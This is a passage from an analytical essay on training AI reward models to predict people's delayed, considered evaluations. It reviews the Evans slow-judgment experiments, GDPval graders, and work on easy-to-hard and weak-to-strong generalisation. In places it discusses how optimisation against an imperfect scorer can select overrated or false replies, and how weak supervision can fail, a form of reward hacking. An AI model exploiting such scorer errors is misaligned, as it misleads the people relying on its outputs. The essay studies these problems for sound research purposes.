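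The site's remedy is to search for such failures deliberately and train the success model on them. That works for pushing objects because anyone can see where the object ended up. But if a system proposes an odd research strategy whose results will take a year to appear, people may not be able to tell until then whether it is a success like Move 37 or a failure like the peculiar arm movement. Optimisation can find behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, but the longer the delay, the harder it is to know whether that behaviour is good.

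### The action-value objection

The argument has a deeper problem. Evans's slides *Predicting Slow Judgment* describe an agent that takes whichever action a person would approve of most after, say, five days' thought. Someone with a perfect predictor of this approval, including approval of everything the action leads to, could score each available action and take the highest-scoring one, with no further training. In reinforcement learning, such a predictor is an *action-value function*, Q(s, a), which gives the return from taking action a in situation s and then acting as well as possible afterwards.

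best action in s = the a that makes Q(s, a) largest

Anyone who knows Q therefore knows the best behaviour, so predicting eventual evaluations perfectly can't be easier than knowing how best to behave.

Premise 1 doesn't help here, because the the reward function was what was succinct in the grid, and Q is far larger. With four possible moves in each of 99 cells, Q has 396 entries. If the discount factor is 0.9 and the robot is six steps from the goal, a step towards the goal has a value of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. A step away has a value of 0.9⁷, or 0.48, because the robot arrives two steps later. Filling in the entries requires knowing how far every cell is from the goal, which is all the robot needed to know to find its way.

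Swamy and colleagues make the same point about language models. In the version of reinforcement learning they use, which favours some randomness, the best policy is

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ available in s. Converting Q into the policy takes only this formula, and a logarithm converts the policy back into Q, up to a constant for each situation that doesn't affect the choice. Getting from the reward to either of them means solving the planning problem. They conclude that learning the optimal Q is effectively learning the optimal policy.

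Predicting values can even be harder than acting well. In *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning*, Feng and Zhong (2023) constructed families of decision problems and asked how complex a circuit or neural network must be to represent each part of the solution. In one family, the rewards and the rules of the environment are simple, but the best policy and its values are both NP-complete, the same class of difficulty as the round-trip problem. In another, the best policy is also simple, and only the values are hard. Similarly, a chess player with one legal move knows what to play but may not know whether the game is lost. Feng and Zhong built these families to separate the three levels of difficulty, so their results show that such cases exist, but not how common they are.

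### What survives the objection

One reply is to score outcomes instead of actions. Working out which earlier actions led to a good outcome is the *credit assignment problem*. Leike and colleagues argue that reward modelling moves this work from the user to the learning algorithm. In the grid, the user names the goal cell and the algorithm finds the route. Robohub describes robot training in which supervisors supply examples of successful end states instead of full demonstrations.

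This reply works only if training carries each action through to its outcome. A grid or a physics simulator does that in moments. But the outcome of a shopping chat is a television in someone's living room, and a model that scores the chat as it ends has to forecast that outcome, so it is scoring an action again. Feng and Zhong's simple families have simple rules for which outcomes follow from which actions, and it is not obvious that television buying does. Scoring outcomes therefore answers the objection for tasks that can be simulated or tested quickly, but much less well for tasks that are difficult because their outcomes are delayed.

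Another reply is that the scorer needn't be right about every possible action. It only has to rank a few candidates from the policy, such as the 25 summaries in Swamy and colleagues' experiment. If it ranks 25 random candidates correctly, the winner will on average be better than about 96% (25/26) of what the policy writes. The scorer doesn't need to be able to write a summary that good, only to identify one when the policy happens to produce it. But repeating this process shifts the policy towards candidates unlike any the scorer was trained on, so over many rounds the objection regains some of its force.

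The scores needn't be exact either. Suppose that no prediction Q̂ is off by more than ε. Let a* be the action that is really best and â the one with the highest predicted score. Then:

Q(â) ≥ Q̂(â) − ε ≥ Q̂(a*) − ε ≥ Q(a*) − 2ε

The first and last steps use the limit on the error, and the middle step holds because â has the highest predicted score. The chosen action is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best one. If predicted ratings on a five-point scale are never off by more than half a point, the chosen action will rate at most one point below the best, so the system could not choose a false claim that would eventually earn 1.5 over an honest reply that would earn 4.

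This guarantee depends on the largest error among the candidates, not the average. A model with a tiny average error can still overrate one reply in a thousand by three points, and a search through many thousands of replies will tend to pick one of those overrated replies.

Despite these replies, the claim that perfect prediction is easier than knowing what to do is false. A weaker claim remains, that an imperfect scorer can improve a policy that is even further from perfect. This is enough for the argument for predicting delayed evaluations, provided that there is some limit on how strongly training optimises the policy against the scorer.

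### Does slow judgment need every human ability?

Slow judgments can involve mathematical reasoning, scientific experiments and moral deliberation. Evans's slides therefore call predicting them *AI-complete*, meaning that a machine would need to match human intelligence in every area to do it in full generality. If so, premise 3 is too optimistic, because a small correction can't turn a first impression of a physics paper into the verdict of someone who has redone the experiment.

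However, the alternatives face the same difficulty. A system that writes good physics papers by imitation also needs to reason about physics. AI-completeness is a reason to expect any approach to struggle with such tasks, and it favours imitation only if judging a paper is harder than writing it.

Evans also proposes giving the predictor a person's quick judgment of each new case, to supply some of the ability it lacks. This is reasonable for checking a few hundred important outputs. Using it in training would lose the main attraction of the approach, which was that training could run without a person.

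A predictor could instead be accurate where possible and report its uncertainty elsewhere, as both Ought and Evans and colleagues recommend. This makes a partial solution safer to use. But the predictor is likely to be uncertain about many of the cases where careful judgment differs most from quick judgment, which are the cases developers wanted it for.

### Which tasks suit the argument

Imitation is hard to improve on when good examples are easy to get. In *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Sagtani and Garg (2026) built a benchmark of 1,877 synthetic tasks in which a model diagnoses failures in AI training runs and a program scores the diagnosis. In a pilot, imitating 1,200 correct examples raised the original model's score on the harder tasks from 0.311 to 0.785, while fifteen steps of reinforcement learning on the program's scores raised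 it only to 0.314. That was a short run, but a 60-step run after imitation produced no detectable improvement on familiar kinds of task and a gain of a third of a percentage point on unfamiliar ones. Sagtani and Garg observe that the errors left after imitation were mostly the same in every attempt, which probably gave the algorithm few better attempts to reinforce.

*Soft-SVeRL* (2026) reports the opposite result. The researchers trained one copy of a model to imitate the outputs of a 120-billion-parameter model, and another by reinforcement learning on scores from a 20-billion-parameter verifier. The second copy did better on every benchmark, while imitation made the model worse at mathematics. Good examples were available here too, so their availability doesn't determine which method works better. In both experiments the scores were available immediately, so the score-based method didn't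 have to predict them, as it would if evaluations were delayed.

Reinforcing directly on delayed evaluations works better when they are plentiful and the wait is tolerable. A retailer that sells 100,000 televisions a quarter could ask every buyer for a rating three months later. If a tenth of them answered, it would have 10,000 real evaluations, and a predictor would mainly shorten the wait between updates. For week-long research projects, one evaluator might manage only ten evaluations a week. A predictor can get more use out of so few by applying what it learned from them to thousands of other outputs. The predictor can't add information about what people will eventually think, so the gain depends on the correction being simpler to learn than the behaviour.

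The argument is therefore most convincing for work that is hard to produce but leaves evidence an evaluator can check, such as a long proof, a piece of software or a report with sources. Good examples of such work are hard to obtain, delayed evaluations are scarce, and the work already contains most of what the later evaluator will notice. Television advice also qualifies if the reward model can see the product data. The argument is weak for short answers, where the whole task is knowing the right answer, and for a new gene in an ecosystem, where forecasting the evaluation well requires most of the ecological knowledge needed to decide whether to release the gene.

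## Predicting slow judgments from fast ones

Researchers can test premise 3, that a few delayed evaluations are enough to correct a model of immediate ones, without training a policy. They collect many fast judgments and a few slow ones, then measure how well a model predicts slow judgments it has not seen. *Fast* and *slow* refer only to the time and research that go into a judgment, so quick mental arithmetic counts as fast. In most of these experiments, people make the slow judgment only minutes after the fast one, with no real consequences in between. They have had time to think and gather evidence, but their values have hardly changed, so this should be an easy version of the problem.

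### A table with most of its cells missing

Evans's slides illustrate the problem with a table in which Alice gives the probability that a political statement is true, first after 20 seconds and finally after days of research.

| Statement | 20 s | 60 s | 320 s | 540 s | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romney cut government in Massachusetts | 50% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 0% |
| Rubio skipped 18 defence votes | 50% | 55% | 55% | 90% | 100% |
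| The Keynesian response is right | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 20% |
| Obama will enforce Sharia law | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The bottom row is easy to predict because Alice's final answer is the same as her first. The Keynesian row is hard because four answers of 50% don't indicate that she will end at 20%. A model can only predict that from other information, such as the statement's wording or other people's opinions of it.

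Adding other people turns the table into a box, with questions along one side, people along another and times along the third. Most of the box is empty, because each person sees only a few questions and slow answers are expensive. Filling in the gaps is called *tensor completion*. The two-dimensional version is familiar from film recommendations, where *collaborative filtering* predicts Alice's rating of a film from the ratings of people who liked the same films as she did. A common method gives every question and every person a short list of numbers and multiplies them together:

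predicted judgment = average + question effect + person effect + a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

The model learns these numbers without being given their meanings. For example, a₁ might be high for true statements about physics, and b₁ might be high for people who know physics. If a₁ is 0.5 and b₁ is 0.4, their product raises the predicted probability by 20 percentage points. The method cannot handle a question that nobody has judged, because it needs at least one judgment to learn the question's numbers.

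According to Ought, a model can treat the fast answers as error-prone versions of the slow ones, or use them as a regulariser, an extra condition that discourages it from fitting the few slow answers too closely.

### With or without a fast judgment of the new case

If the model has fast judgments only in its training data, it has to predict Alice's slow judgment of a new statement without any new input from her. If it also has her fast judgment of the new statement, it only needs to predict how she will revise that judgment.

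Training a policy without a person in the loop requires predicting slow judgments without being given the fast ones. An accuracy figure from an experiment that supplied the fast judgment therefore overstates how well the same model would work as a reward model. Evans's pilot study supplied the fast judgment, and his slides list predicting without it as future work.

### The 2018 experiment

Existing datasets of film reviews, court verdicts and referees' scores for academic papers contained slow judgments but no fast judgments by the same people. They also didn't record whether a referee had spent ten minutes or two hours on a paper. Evans and colleagues therefore collected about 25,000 judgments of their own from more than 800 volunteers on two tasks.

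In the Fermi task, people had to estimate, without looking anything up, whether one quantity was smaller than another. One question was whether the population of Moscow, multiplied by the smaller angle in degrees between the hands of a clock at 1:45, is less than 15 million. Moscow has over 12 million people, so the answer is no for any angle above 1.25 degrees, and someone who notices this doesn't need to calculate the angle. In the Politifact task, people judged whether a statement by a politician or journalist was true, and could search the web. Verdicts by the fact-checking site PolitiFact served as the correct answers.

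On Fermi, each person gave a probability within 15 seconds, then had 60 more seconds to revise it, and then another 180. On Politifact, the three periods were 30, 90 and 360 seconds. The slowest judgments therefore took at most 4 minutes 15 seconds on Fermi and 8 minutes on Politifact, and people could stop earlier.

The Fermi data contained 18,577 judgments by 619 people on 2,379 questions. If every person had judged every question at all three times, there would have been 4.4 million judgments, so the data covered about 0.4% of the possible total. The Politifact data contained 7,974 judgments by 594 people on 1,769 statements.

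The models had to predict held-out slow judgments. To imitate a developer with few slow labels, the researchers hid many of those they had. Light masking left slow judgments for 10% of the question-and-person pairs in the training data, and heavy masking left them for 3%, or fewer than 200 slow labels on Fermi. Both kept the fast judgments. To limit how much the models could rely on a person's own quicker answers, the researchers also removed that person's medium judgment of each test question and, in 80% of cases, the fast one. The models could still learn from other people's answers to the same question.

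The table gives the mean squared error of each method, where 0 is perfect.

| Method | Fermi, all slow labels | Fermi, light masking | Fermi, heavy masking | Politifact, all slow labels | Politifact, light masking | Politifact, heavy masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical regression | 0.098 | 0.107 | 0.114 | 0.123 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
| Matrix factorisation | 0.102 | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.124 | 0.126 | 0.127 |
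| Nearest neighbours | 0.115 | 0.125 | 0.134 | 0.127 | 0.130 | 0.133 |
| Neural network | 0.136 | 0.136 | 0.138 | 0.130 | 0.131 | 0.129 |
| Neural network, straight-line change over time | 0.137 | 0.141 | 0.141 | 0.131 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| Always guess 50% | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.138 | 0.137 | 0.137 | 0.137 |
| Told the truth, predicts full confidence | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.216 | 0.242 | 0.242 | 0.242 |
| Told the truth, predicts the average answer | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.112 | 0.112 | 0.112 |

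Matrix factorisation is the multiplication method above. To fit the box into a matrix, the researchers treated Alice at 15 seconds and Alice at four minutes as two different people. The hierarchical regression pools everyone's answers to a question and extends their trend over time, ignoring who gave them and what the question was about.

Always guessing 50% on Fermi gives a squared error of 0.138. The square root of that is 0.37, so a typical slow judgment was 37 points away from 50%, at around 13% or 87%. The best model reduced the squared error to 0.098, a typical miss of 31 points. On Politifact, the best model typically missed by 35 points, compared with 37 for guessing 50%.

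The masking results look better for premise 3. On Fermi, the regression beat guessing 50% by 0.040 with all the slow labels and by 0.024 with 3% of them, so it kept 60% of its advantage. But the experiment had no model trained on those few slow labels alone, so there is no way to tell how much of the remaining advantage came from the fast judgments. The smallest differences in the table are also unreliable, since matrix factorisation did slightly better on Fermi under heavy masking than under light masking, and having fewer labels is unlikely to have helped it.

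A model that was given the right answers and predicted that everyone would give them with full confidence did much worse than guessing 50%, because people hedge and make mistakes. A model that instead predicted people's average answer to true statements when a statement was true, and their average answer to false statements when it was false, did much better. On Politifact it beat every model that had learned from people's judgments, and Evans and colleagues concluded that a language model good enough to work out the truth could improve the predictions.

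### What went wrong

Evans and colleagues considered the dataset a failure as a testing ground. One of their three reasons was that the fast and slow judgments were too similar, although the slow ones were significantly more accurate. A model can then do well by treating the two as the same, so its performance is little evidence of whether it can learn a correction. They recommended tasks that require people to do more research and in which each extra bit of work improves the answer a little, since people won't put in effort that seems unlikely to help.

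Collaborative filtering relies on differences between people, but these were also hard to tell from noise. Half the participants answered five questions or fewer. When the researchers ranked people on one half of their answers and checked the ranking on the other half, they could not rule out that the best two-thirds were all equally good. The answers also carried little information, because many questions were so easy that people gave 95% or more, or so hard that they stayed near 50%. Ratings on a richer scale, or written reviews, would carry more information but be harder to predict.

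The models could make little use of the questions' wording because, with fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models the team tried mostly memorised the training data. The team suggested collecting millions of questions, mostly with fast judgments, or choosing a task where a language model's existing knowledge would help. They had also started a third task, in which researchers rated how useful machine learning papers were for their own work, but too few volunteers took part. That task would have been closer to the evaluations developers care about, since there is no official answer to how useful a paper is to a particular reader.

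The pilot had found a bigger difference between fast and slow judgments, at least on Fermi. It used paid workers, 500 questions per task and four time limits, from 5 to 320 seconds on Fermi and from 20 to 540 on Politifact. The table shows how often answers were on the correct side of 50%.

| Task | Chance level | Quickest judgment | Slowest judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi | 51% | 59% | 79% |
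| Politifact | 52% | 56% | 65% |

Few of the pilot's Politifact participants used all the time they had. Their squared error tended to rise with time, even though they were right more often, because their confidence grew faster than their accuracy. For example, someone who answers 50% has a squared error of 0.25 whichever answer is correct. If they later give 90% to the answer they favour but are right only 65% of the time, their average error is 0.65 × 0.01 + 0.35 × 0.81, or 0.29. A model trained to predict these slow judgments would have learned to reproduce the overconfidence too.

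The 2018 results show that a model can predict slow judgments slightly better than chance from few labels, on tasks where the slow judgments did not take very long. They therefore neither confirm nor refute premise 3.

### Dividing a budget between fast and slow labels

In the pilot, Evans also held the total human time fixed and varied how people divided it between quick and slower judgments. Models learned more from a mix with 2.3 quick judgments for each slower one than from a mix with 9.8, so collecting as many quick judgments as possible was not the best use of the time. The right mix depends on how closely fast and slow ratings agree, and can be calculated exactly for one simple purpose.

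Suppose a developer has 100 hours to estimate the average slow rating of a system's outputs, and a slow rating takes an hour while a fast one takes a minute. If both kinds of rating are scaled to have a variance of 1 and their correlation is r, the best linear prediction of the slow rating from the fast one has a variance of r². The prediction error has a variance of 1 − r² and is uncorrelated with the prediction.

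The developer can average the predicted part over every output with a fast rating, but can average the remainder only over the outputs that have both ratings. The variance of an average is the variance of one item divided by the number of items, so adding the two averages gives an estimate with

variance = (1 − r²)/n_slow + r²/n_fast

n_fast is the number of all outputs with a fast rating, and the outputs with slow ratings must be a random sample of them. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general formula that reduces to this one when the prediction is calibrated.

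Spending all 100 hours on slow ratings gives a variance of 1/100, or 0.0100. The alternatives in the table also take 100 hours.

| Labels bought | Correlation r | Calculation | Variance | Slow labels needed for the same precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 slow | any | 1/100 | 0.0100 | 100 |
| 80 slow, 1,200 fast | 0.8 | 0.36/80 + 0.64/1,200 | 0.0050 | 199 |
| 80 slow, 1,200 fast | 0.3 | 0.91/80 + 0.09/1,200 | 0.0114 | 87 |
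| 96 slow, 234 fast | 0.3 | 0.91/96 + 0.09/234 | 0.0099 | 101 |

At a correlation of 0.8, the fast ratings help as much as another 99 hours of work. At 0.3, the same mix is worse than using only slow ratings, because the developer gave up 20 slow ratings to get the fast ones. The last row shows the best possible mix at 0.3, based on a rule that Angelopoulos and colleagues prove, and it gains almost nothing over slow ratings alone. Below a correlation of about 0.25, no mix beats using only slow ratings, given the same trade-off between fast and slow ratings.

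A minute per fast rating may be optimistic. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), unassisted raters managed about 25 ratings an hour. At that pace, 20 hours would yield about 500 fast ratings instead of 1,200, and the variance at a correlation of 0.8 would be 0.0058. If a program produced the fast ratings, the developer could use all 20 hours to collect 100 slow ones, and the variance could fall as low as 0.36/100, or 0.0036. At this correlation, even unlimited fast ratings therefore make each slow rating as informative as at most 2.8 slow ratings used alone.

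Angelopoulos and colleagues also let the developer send an output for a slow rating more often when the fast rating is likely to be wrong. In a test without human raters, they estimated how often one chatbot beats another, using a small language model as the cheap rater and the majority verdict of ten runs of a larger one as the expensive rater. For one level of precision, their method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. The method also saved money on a question-answering dataset with human ratings, but choosing which outputs to send worked little better than sending them at random.

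All of this applies to averages, which are enough to show whether a new version of a system is better than the old one. A reward model, however, has to score single outputs. At a correlation of r = 0.8, the typical error for a single output is 0.6 standard deviations, however many fast ratings the developer collects. If the ratings follow a normal distribution, the fast ratings put two random outputs in the same order as the slow ones 80% of the time at r = 0.8, and 60% of the time at r = 0.3. The developer also has to collect new slow ratings when the policy changes, because r may be different for the new outputs, particularly if the policy was trained to maximise the predicted slow rating.

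### What language models have changed

The 2018 models could barely use a question's wording, a limitation that language models have largely removed. For *GDPval* (2025), Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues at OpenAI had experienced professionals compare work from their own occupation, such as spreadsheets and slide decks, without telling them which came from a person and which from an AI system. The tasks took a professional seven hours on average, and each comparison took over an hour. The team then trained a grader based on GPT-5 to make the same comparisons.

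The grader agreed with an expert 65.7% of the time, and two experts agreed with each other 70.8% of the time. A tie counted as half an agreement when the other side picked a winner. Picking a winner at random would score 50%, so the grader's score was about three quarters of the way from chance to the score of a second expert. The grader did this without a person's fast judgment to start from, and none of the 2018 methods could have read the documents.

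The grader agreed with experts most often about the outputs of weaker models, which are easy to tell from an expert's work and usually lose to it. It agreed less often about the outputs of OpenAI's more capable models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connect this to evidence that models favour their own answers. The lower agreement is a weakness because a developer training a new model would need the grader most for the outputs of capable models. The averages also leave out 12 of the 220 tasks, which the grader could not grade reliably.

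Using several models as judges doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three small models from different companies agreed with each other in 72% to 77% of cases when judging the same kind of comparison. High agreement can mean that the judges are right or that they make the same mistakes, and only comparing their judgments with those of experts can show which.

Language models' ability to judge whether a statement is true has improved less than it seems. DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking*, tested 15 models from 2024 and early 2025 on over 6,000 claims from PolitiFact, the site used for the 2018 task. The models chose among PolitiFact's six verdicts, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models answering from memory scored 0.1 to 0.3 on a measure where 1 is perfect and every verdict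 counts equally. Web search raised GPT-4o's score by 0.50, but GPT-4o linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim in 46% of its answers.

With summaries of PolitiFact's articles, the best model scored 0.90. Each summary ended with the verdict, and 98% of the time the six summaries supplied included the one for the right article, so the model mostly had to find the verdict and copy it. This is useful for someone who wants to know what fact-checkers have already concluded, but a model can't look up a delayed evaluation that nobody has made yet. The scores of 0.1 to 0.3 are therefore the relevant ones for prediction, although newer models may do better.

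Language models still have difficulty predicting how particular people differ, or how their opinions change. A good test is the *deliberative poll*, which surveys a representative group, gives them information and time for discussion, and surveys them again. *DeliberationBench* (2026) describes the purpose of such polls as finding out what the public would think with the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Average opinions often shift substantially, but *Beyond Polarization* (2026) reports that in three large deliberative polls people changed places relative to one another instead of moving together. If everybody shifted by the same amount, r would be 1 and a handful of slow judgments would be enough to learn the correction.

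In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce a 2017 poll on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. For each of six recent language models, they created 498 simulated citizens, each with the age, sex, province, occupation and party of a real respondent. The simulated citizens answered the survey, read summaries of both sides' arguments, debated in groups of six and answered again.

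Of the real panel members who took a side, 57.0% favoured resuming construction at the start, 59.3% after studying the material and 59.2% after the discussions. In the six simulated panels, support for resuming ranged from 29% to 89% at the start, depending on the language model, and from 31% to 49% after the debate, so all six ended with a majority for halting. A forecast that repeated the first survey's result would have been wrong by about two points, while the closest simulated panel was wrong by ten.

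The final shares moved by at most nine points when the researchers hid the other participants' contributions, even though the simulated discussions looked convincing, with participants answering each other's arguments and changing their minds. The models also made people too alike. In a separate survey, two real Koreans of the same sex, age group, education and region gave the same first and second choices 4% to 8% of the time, compared with 46% to 47% for two people simulated by the main model.

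Telling each simulated citizen the real respondent's answer from the first survey brought the final shares closer to the real ones, mostly because the simulated citizens took the side they were told. Having the early judgment makes prediction easier, but the test was hard in other respects because the models ran with their reasoning switched off and had only five facts about each person. A model with a person's past ratings and written comments might do better.

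More capable models aren't necessarily better at predicting people's judgments. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) had 1,648 people make six well-studied kinds of decision through a chatbot, some after more demanding conversations. The participants showed familiar biases, such as preferring the option already in place. Models from the GPT-4 family predicted individual decisions better than the newer GPT-5 did. These were quick decisions rather than considered ones, but the 2018 study had a similar result, in which the method that knew every right answer predicted people worse than guessing 50% did.

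Fast and slow judgments were too similar in 2018. Fixing that requires better data rather than better models, and these newer studies don't supply it. The GDPval experts spent over an hour on each comparison, but nobody recorded their first impressions. The Korean committee surveyed the same people repeatedly but released individual answers only from the first survey. Without both judgments from the same person, nobody can calculate r or tell which first impressions tend to be wrong. Asking each GDPval expert for a verdict after the first minute would have added less than 2% to the time and produced the paired judgments that Evans and colleagues were trying to collect.

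## Generalising to cases that nobody has judged

The models in the 2018 experiment had at least a few slow judgments to learn from, but for a new kind of work there may be none. If a company releases a system that runs year-long research projects, people won't be able to judge a finished project for a year. Until then, a reward model can only be trained on judgments of other things.

Researchers have tested whether models generalise from easy cases to hard ones, from a weak judge's labels to verdicts better than the judge's own, and from short texts to long ones. None of these tests involves extrapolating from immediate feedback to delayed evaluations, but each resembles it in some way.

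### From easy problems to hard ones

A model that learns a general standard from outputs people can judge immediately, such as a rude reply, might apply it to outputs whose faults take months to appear. Experiments on *easy-to-hard generalisation* imitate this by training a model on easy problems with reliable labels and testing it on hard ones. However, these experiments don't require the model to predict later events. The answer to a hard mathematics problem follows from the question, while a television's rating after three months depends on whether it breaks down.

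The argument for predicting evaluations also requires a model's judgment to generalise further than its behaviour does. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested this most closely in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. They used MATH, a collection of 12,500 competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5, and gave their models solutions only for levels 1 to 3. They trained one model to write solutions and another, the evaluator, to judge whether each step of a solution was correct. The first model then wrote many solutions to each test problem, and the researchers chose the final answer by vote, either counting every solution equally or giving more weight to those the evaluator scored highly. Weighted voting was more accurate, especially on the harder levels. The researchers concluded that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do.

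That inference is indirect, because the most common answer is wrong more often on hard problems, which gives a competent evaluator more mistakes to correct there. The writers also generalised fairly well. Even where leaving out the hard problems lowered the score most, a writer shown only easy problems solved 32.2% of the whole test, against 35.4% for a writer shown every level.

The researchers also trained the writer against the evaluator's scores. The table converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

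| Training of the writer | Easy problems solved, of 238 | Hard problems solved, of 262 |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of solutions to easy problems | 67 | 32 |
| Then reinforcement on easy problems, for correct answers | 100 | 37 |
| Or reinforcement on all problems, with the evaluator's scores as well | 108 | 39 |

Most of the improvement was on easy problems. On the hard ones, adding the evaluator's scores led to two more solved problems than reinforcement on easy problems alone, which could easily be chance. When training started from better example solutions, the three methods solved 39, 40 and 42 hard problems. With a different training algorithm, adding hard problems that only the evaluator could score reduced the number solved from 42 to 28. The experiment is decent evidence that an evaluator can pick out good answers to problems harder than those it learned from, but weak evidence that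 training on its scores improves behaviour on the harder problems.

Using the evaluator to pick among candidates also helped in a programming test. For each interview-level problem, a reward model trained only on introductory exercises picked the program it rated highest out of 16. This raised the share of fully correct programs to 10.7%, from 6.0% when using the program-writing model's single most likely attempt.

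Mathematics may suit this approach unusually well. A long proof consists of short steps, many of which look like steps in easier proofs, and if every step is right, the whole proof is right. The same isn't true of advice about a research direction, where each sentence can be sensible and the project can still fail.

It is also unclear why a separate evaluator sometimes generalises better. Swamy and colleagues explained this by arguing that judging is simpler than writing. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) examines a related case, in which researchers turn a language model's own probabilities into scores. These scores generalise worse than those of a separate reward model. The paper proves that a language model used this way can separate right answers from wrong ones while barely becoming more likely to write the right ones, so the need to learn to write good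 answers as well as recognise them can't explain the difference.

### How far easy examples reach

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, measured how much of the benefit of hard training data a developer can get from easy data alone:

supervision gap recovered = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Each term is a model's accuracy on hard questions after it has been trained on easy examples, hard examples or no examples. For instance, if accuracy is 50% with no training, 60% after training on hard examples and 58% after training on easy ones, then the easy examples recover 8 points of the 10-point gap, or 80%.

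On four sets of questions, from school science to general-knowledge trivia, easy examples usually recovered between 70% and 100% of the improvement that hard examples gave. Ten examples in the prompt were often enough. Ten questions can't teach much science, so Hase and colleagues believe that the examples draw out knowledge the model already has. In many comparisons where hard examples cost twice as much to collect, easy data gave better results.

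This is encouraging for reward models, but also for methods that train behaviour directly, since the models in the study were answering questions rather than judging answers. If behaviour generalises this well, there is less reason to use an evaluator. The distinction is blurry here, because choosing one of four answers is already a kind of judging. Easy data did worse when the team fine-tuned models on arithmetic word problems, where the models had to write the answers themselves.

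The results also depended on how much harder the test questions were than the training examples. For college science questions, training on eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap, and training on third-grade examples recovered 57%. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) reports less encouraging results. It sorted the questions of six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty, based on how language models had performed on them rather than on school grades. Training on one level helped less as the test questions became easier or harder than that level, in every model family and size tested.

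Other results depend on the task. In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026), training on easy problems improved performance on hard ones with nearly every training method, though not with plain imitation. Transferring a skill to the same kind of problem in a different format was harder. Hard examples worked better than easy ones in *SalamandraTA at WMT 2026 Terminology Shared Task* (2026), where a translation system had to use prescribed technical terms. With the same amount of data, it got 89.9% of the terms right after training on only hard examples and 78.7% after training on only easy ones. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), where one model was trained on another's guidance, very easy and very hard mathematics problems both generally worked less well than a varied mixture.

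These results suggest that predictions of delayed evaluations will be more reliable when the model has learned from judgments made closer to the delay in question. For example, a model trained on judgments made after a week would probably predict judgments made after three months better than one trained only on first impressions.

### From a weak judge to a stronger model

The training labels in the examples so far have been correct. With immediate feedback, people also rate cases they can't judge well, and they make systematic mistakes. For example, the television customers gave high ratings to false claims. A reward model for delayed evaluation has to learn from such labels without learning the mistakes.

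Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this at OpenAI using a small language model in place of the fallible person. They trained the small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the larger model on correct labels. Their measure of success is

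performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

The student is the large model trained on labels from the small model, its supervisor, and the ceiling is the large model trained on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 70% and the ceiling 80%, the student has recovered half of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of the gap.

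Students almost always beat their supervisors. How much they recovered varied widely between tasks.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging sentiment or common sense | Often above 50% for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% for some small gaps |
| Predicting people's preferences between chatbot replies | About 10%, almost never above 20% |

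The task in the bottom row is the closest to predicting evaluations, and it had the worst results. Burns and colleagues left open why, but they found ways to improve the results. On the language tasks, they rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when those contradicted the supervisor's labels. This raised the recovered share from about 25% to nearly 80% when the size gap between supervisor and student was largest. For chatbot preferences, they first trained the student on the text of the conversations without the preferences, which added 10 to 20 percentage points. When they also stopped training at the best moment, the share reached 30% or 40%, but finding that moment required the correct labels.

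Stopping early helped because the students began to copy their supervisors' errors. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited weak labels, a student should end up imitating its supervisor perfectly. When supervisors were much weaker than students, the students' accuracy on chatbot preferences often rose and then fell before they had seen all the data once. A developer with millions of end-of-chat ratings and no later ones may therefore not benefit from using them all, because more ratings can teach the model the customers' mistakes more thoroughly.

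Later theoretical work reaches similar conclusions. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in one mathematical model of the problem, training on weak labels doesn't converge on the right answer. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on the student's error that depend on the supervisor's quality, and advises against training for too long.

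The kind of mistakes a supervisor makes matters as well as the number. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that students improved less when their supervisors were more similar to them, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and improvement. Students correctly answered 71.9% of the questions that the supervisor got wrong but the large model got right after training on correct labels, so they were drawing on their own knowledge. They also correctly answered 42.2% of the questions that only the supervisor had got right, so they had learned something from it too. A television customer could similarly contribute knowledge of what they want from a television, even when they are wrong about which one has it.

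A customer who believes a false claim lacks evidence, not ability, so a more capable reward model can't correct the mistake unless it can see the product data.

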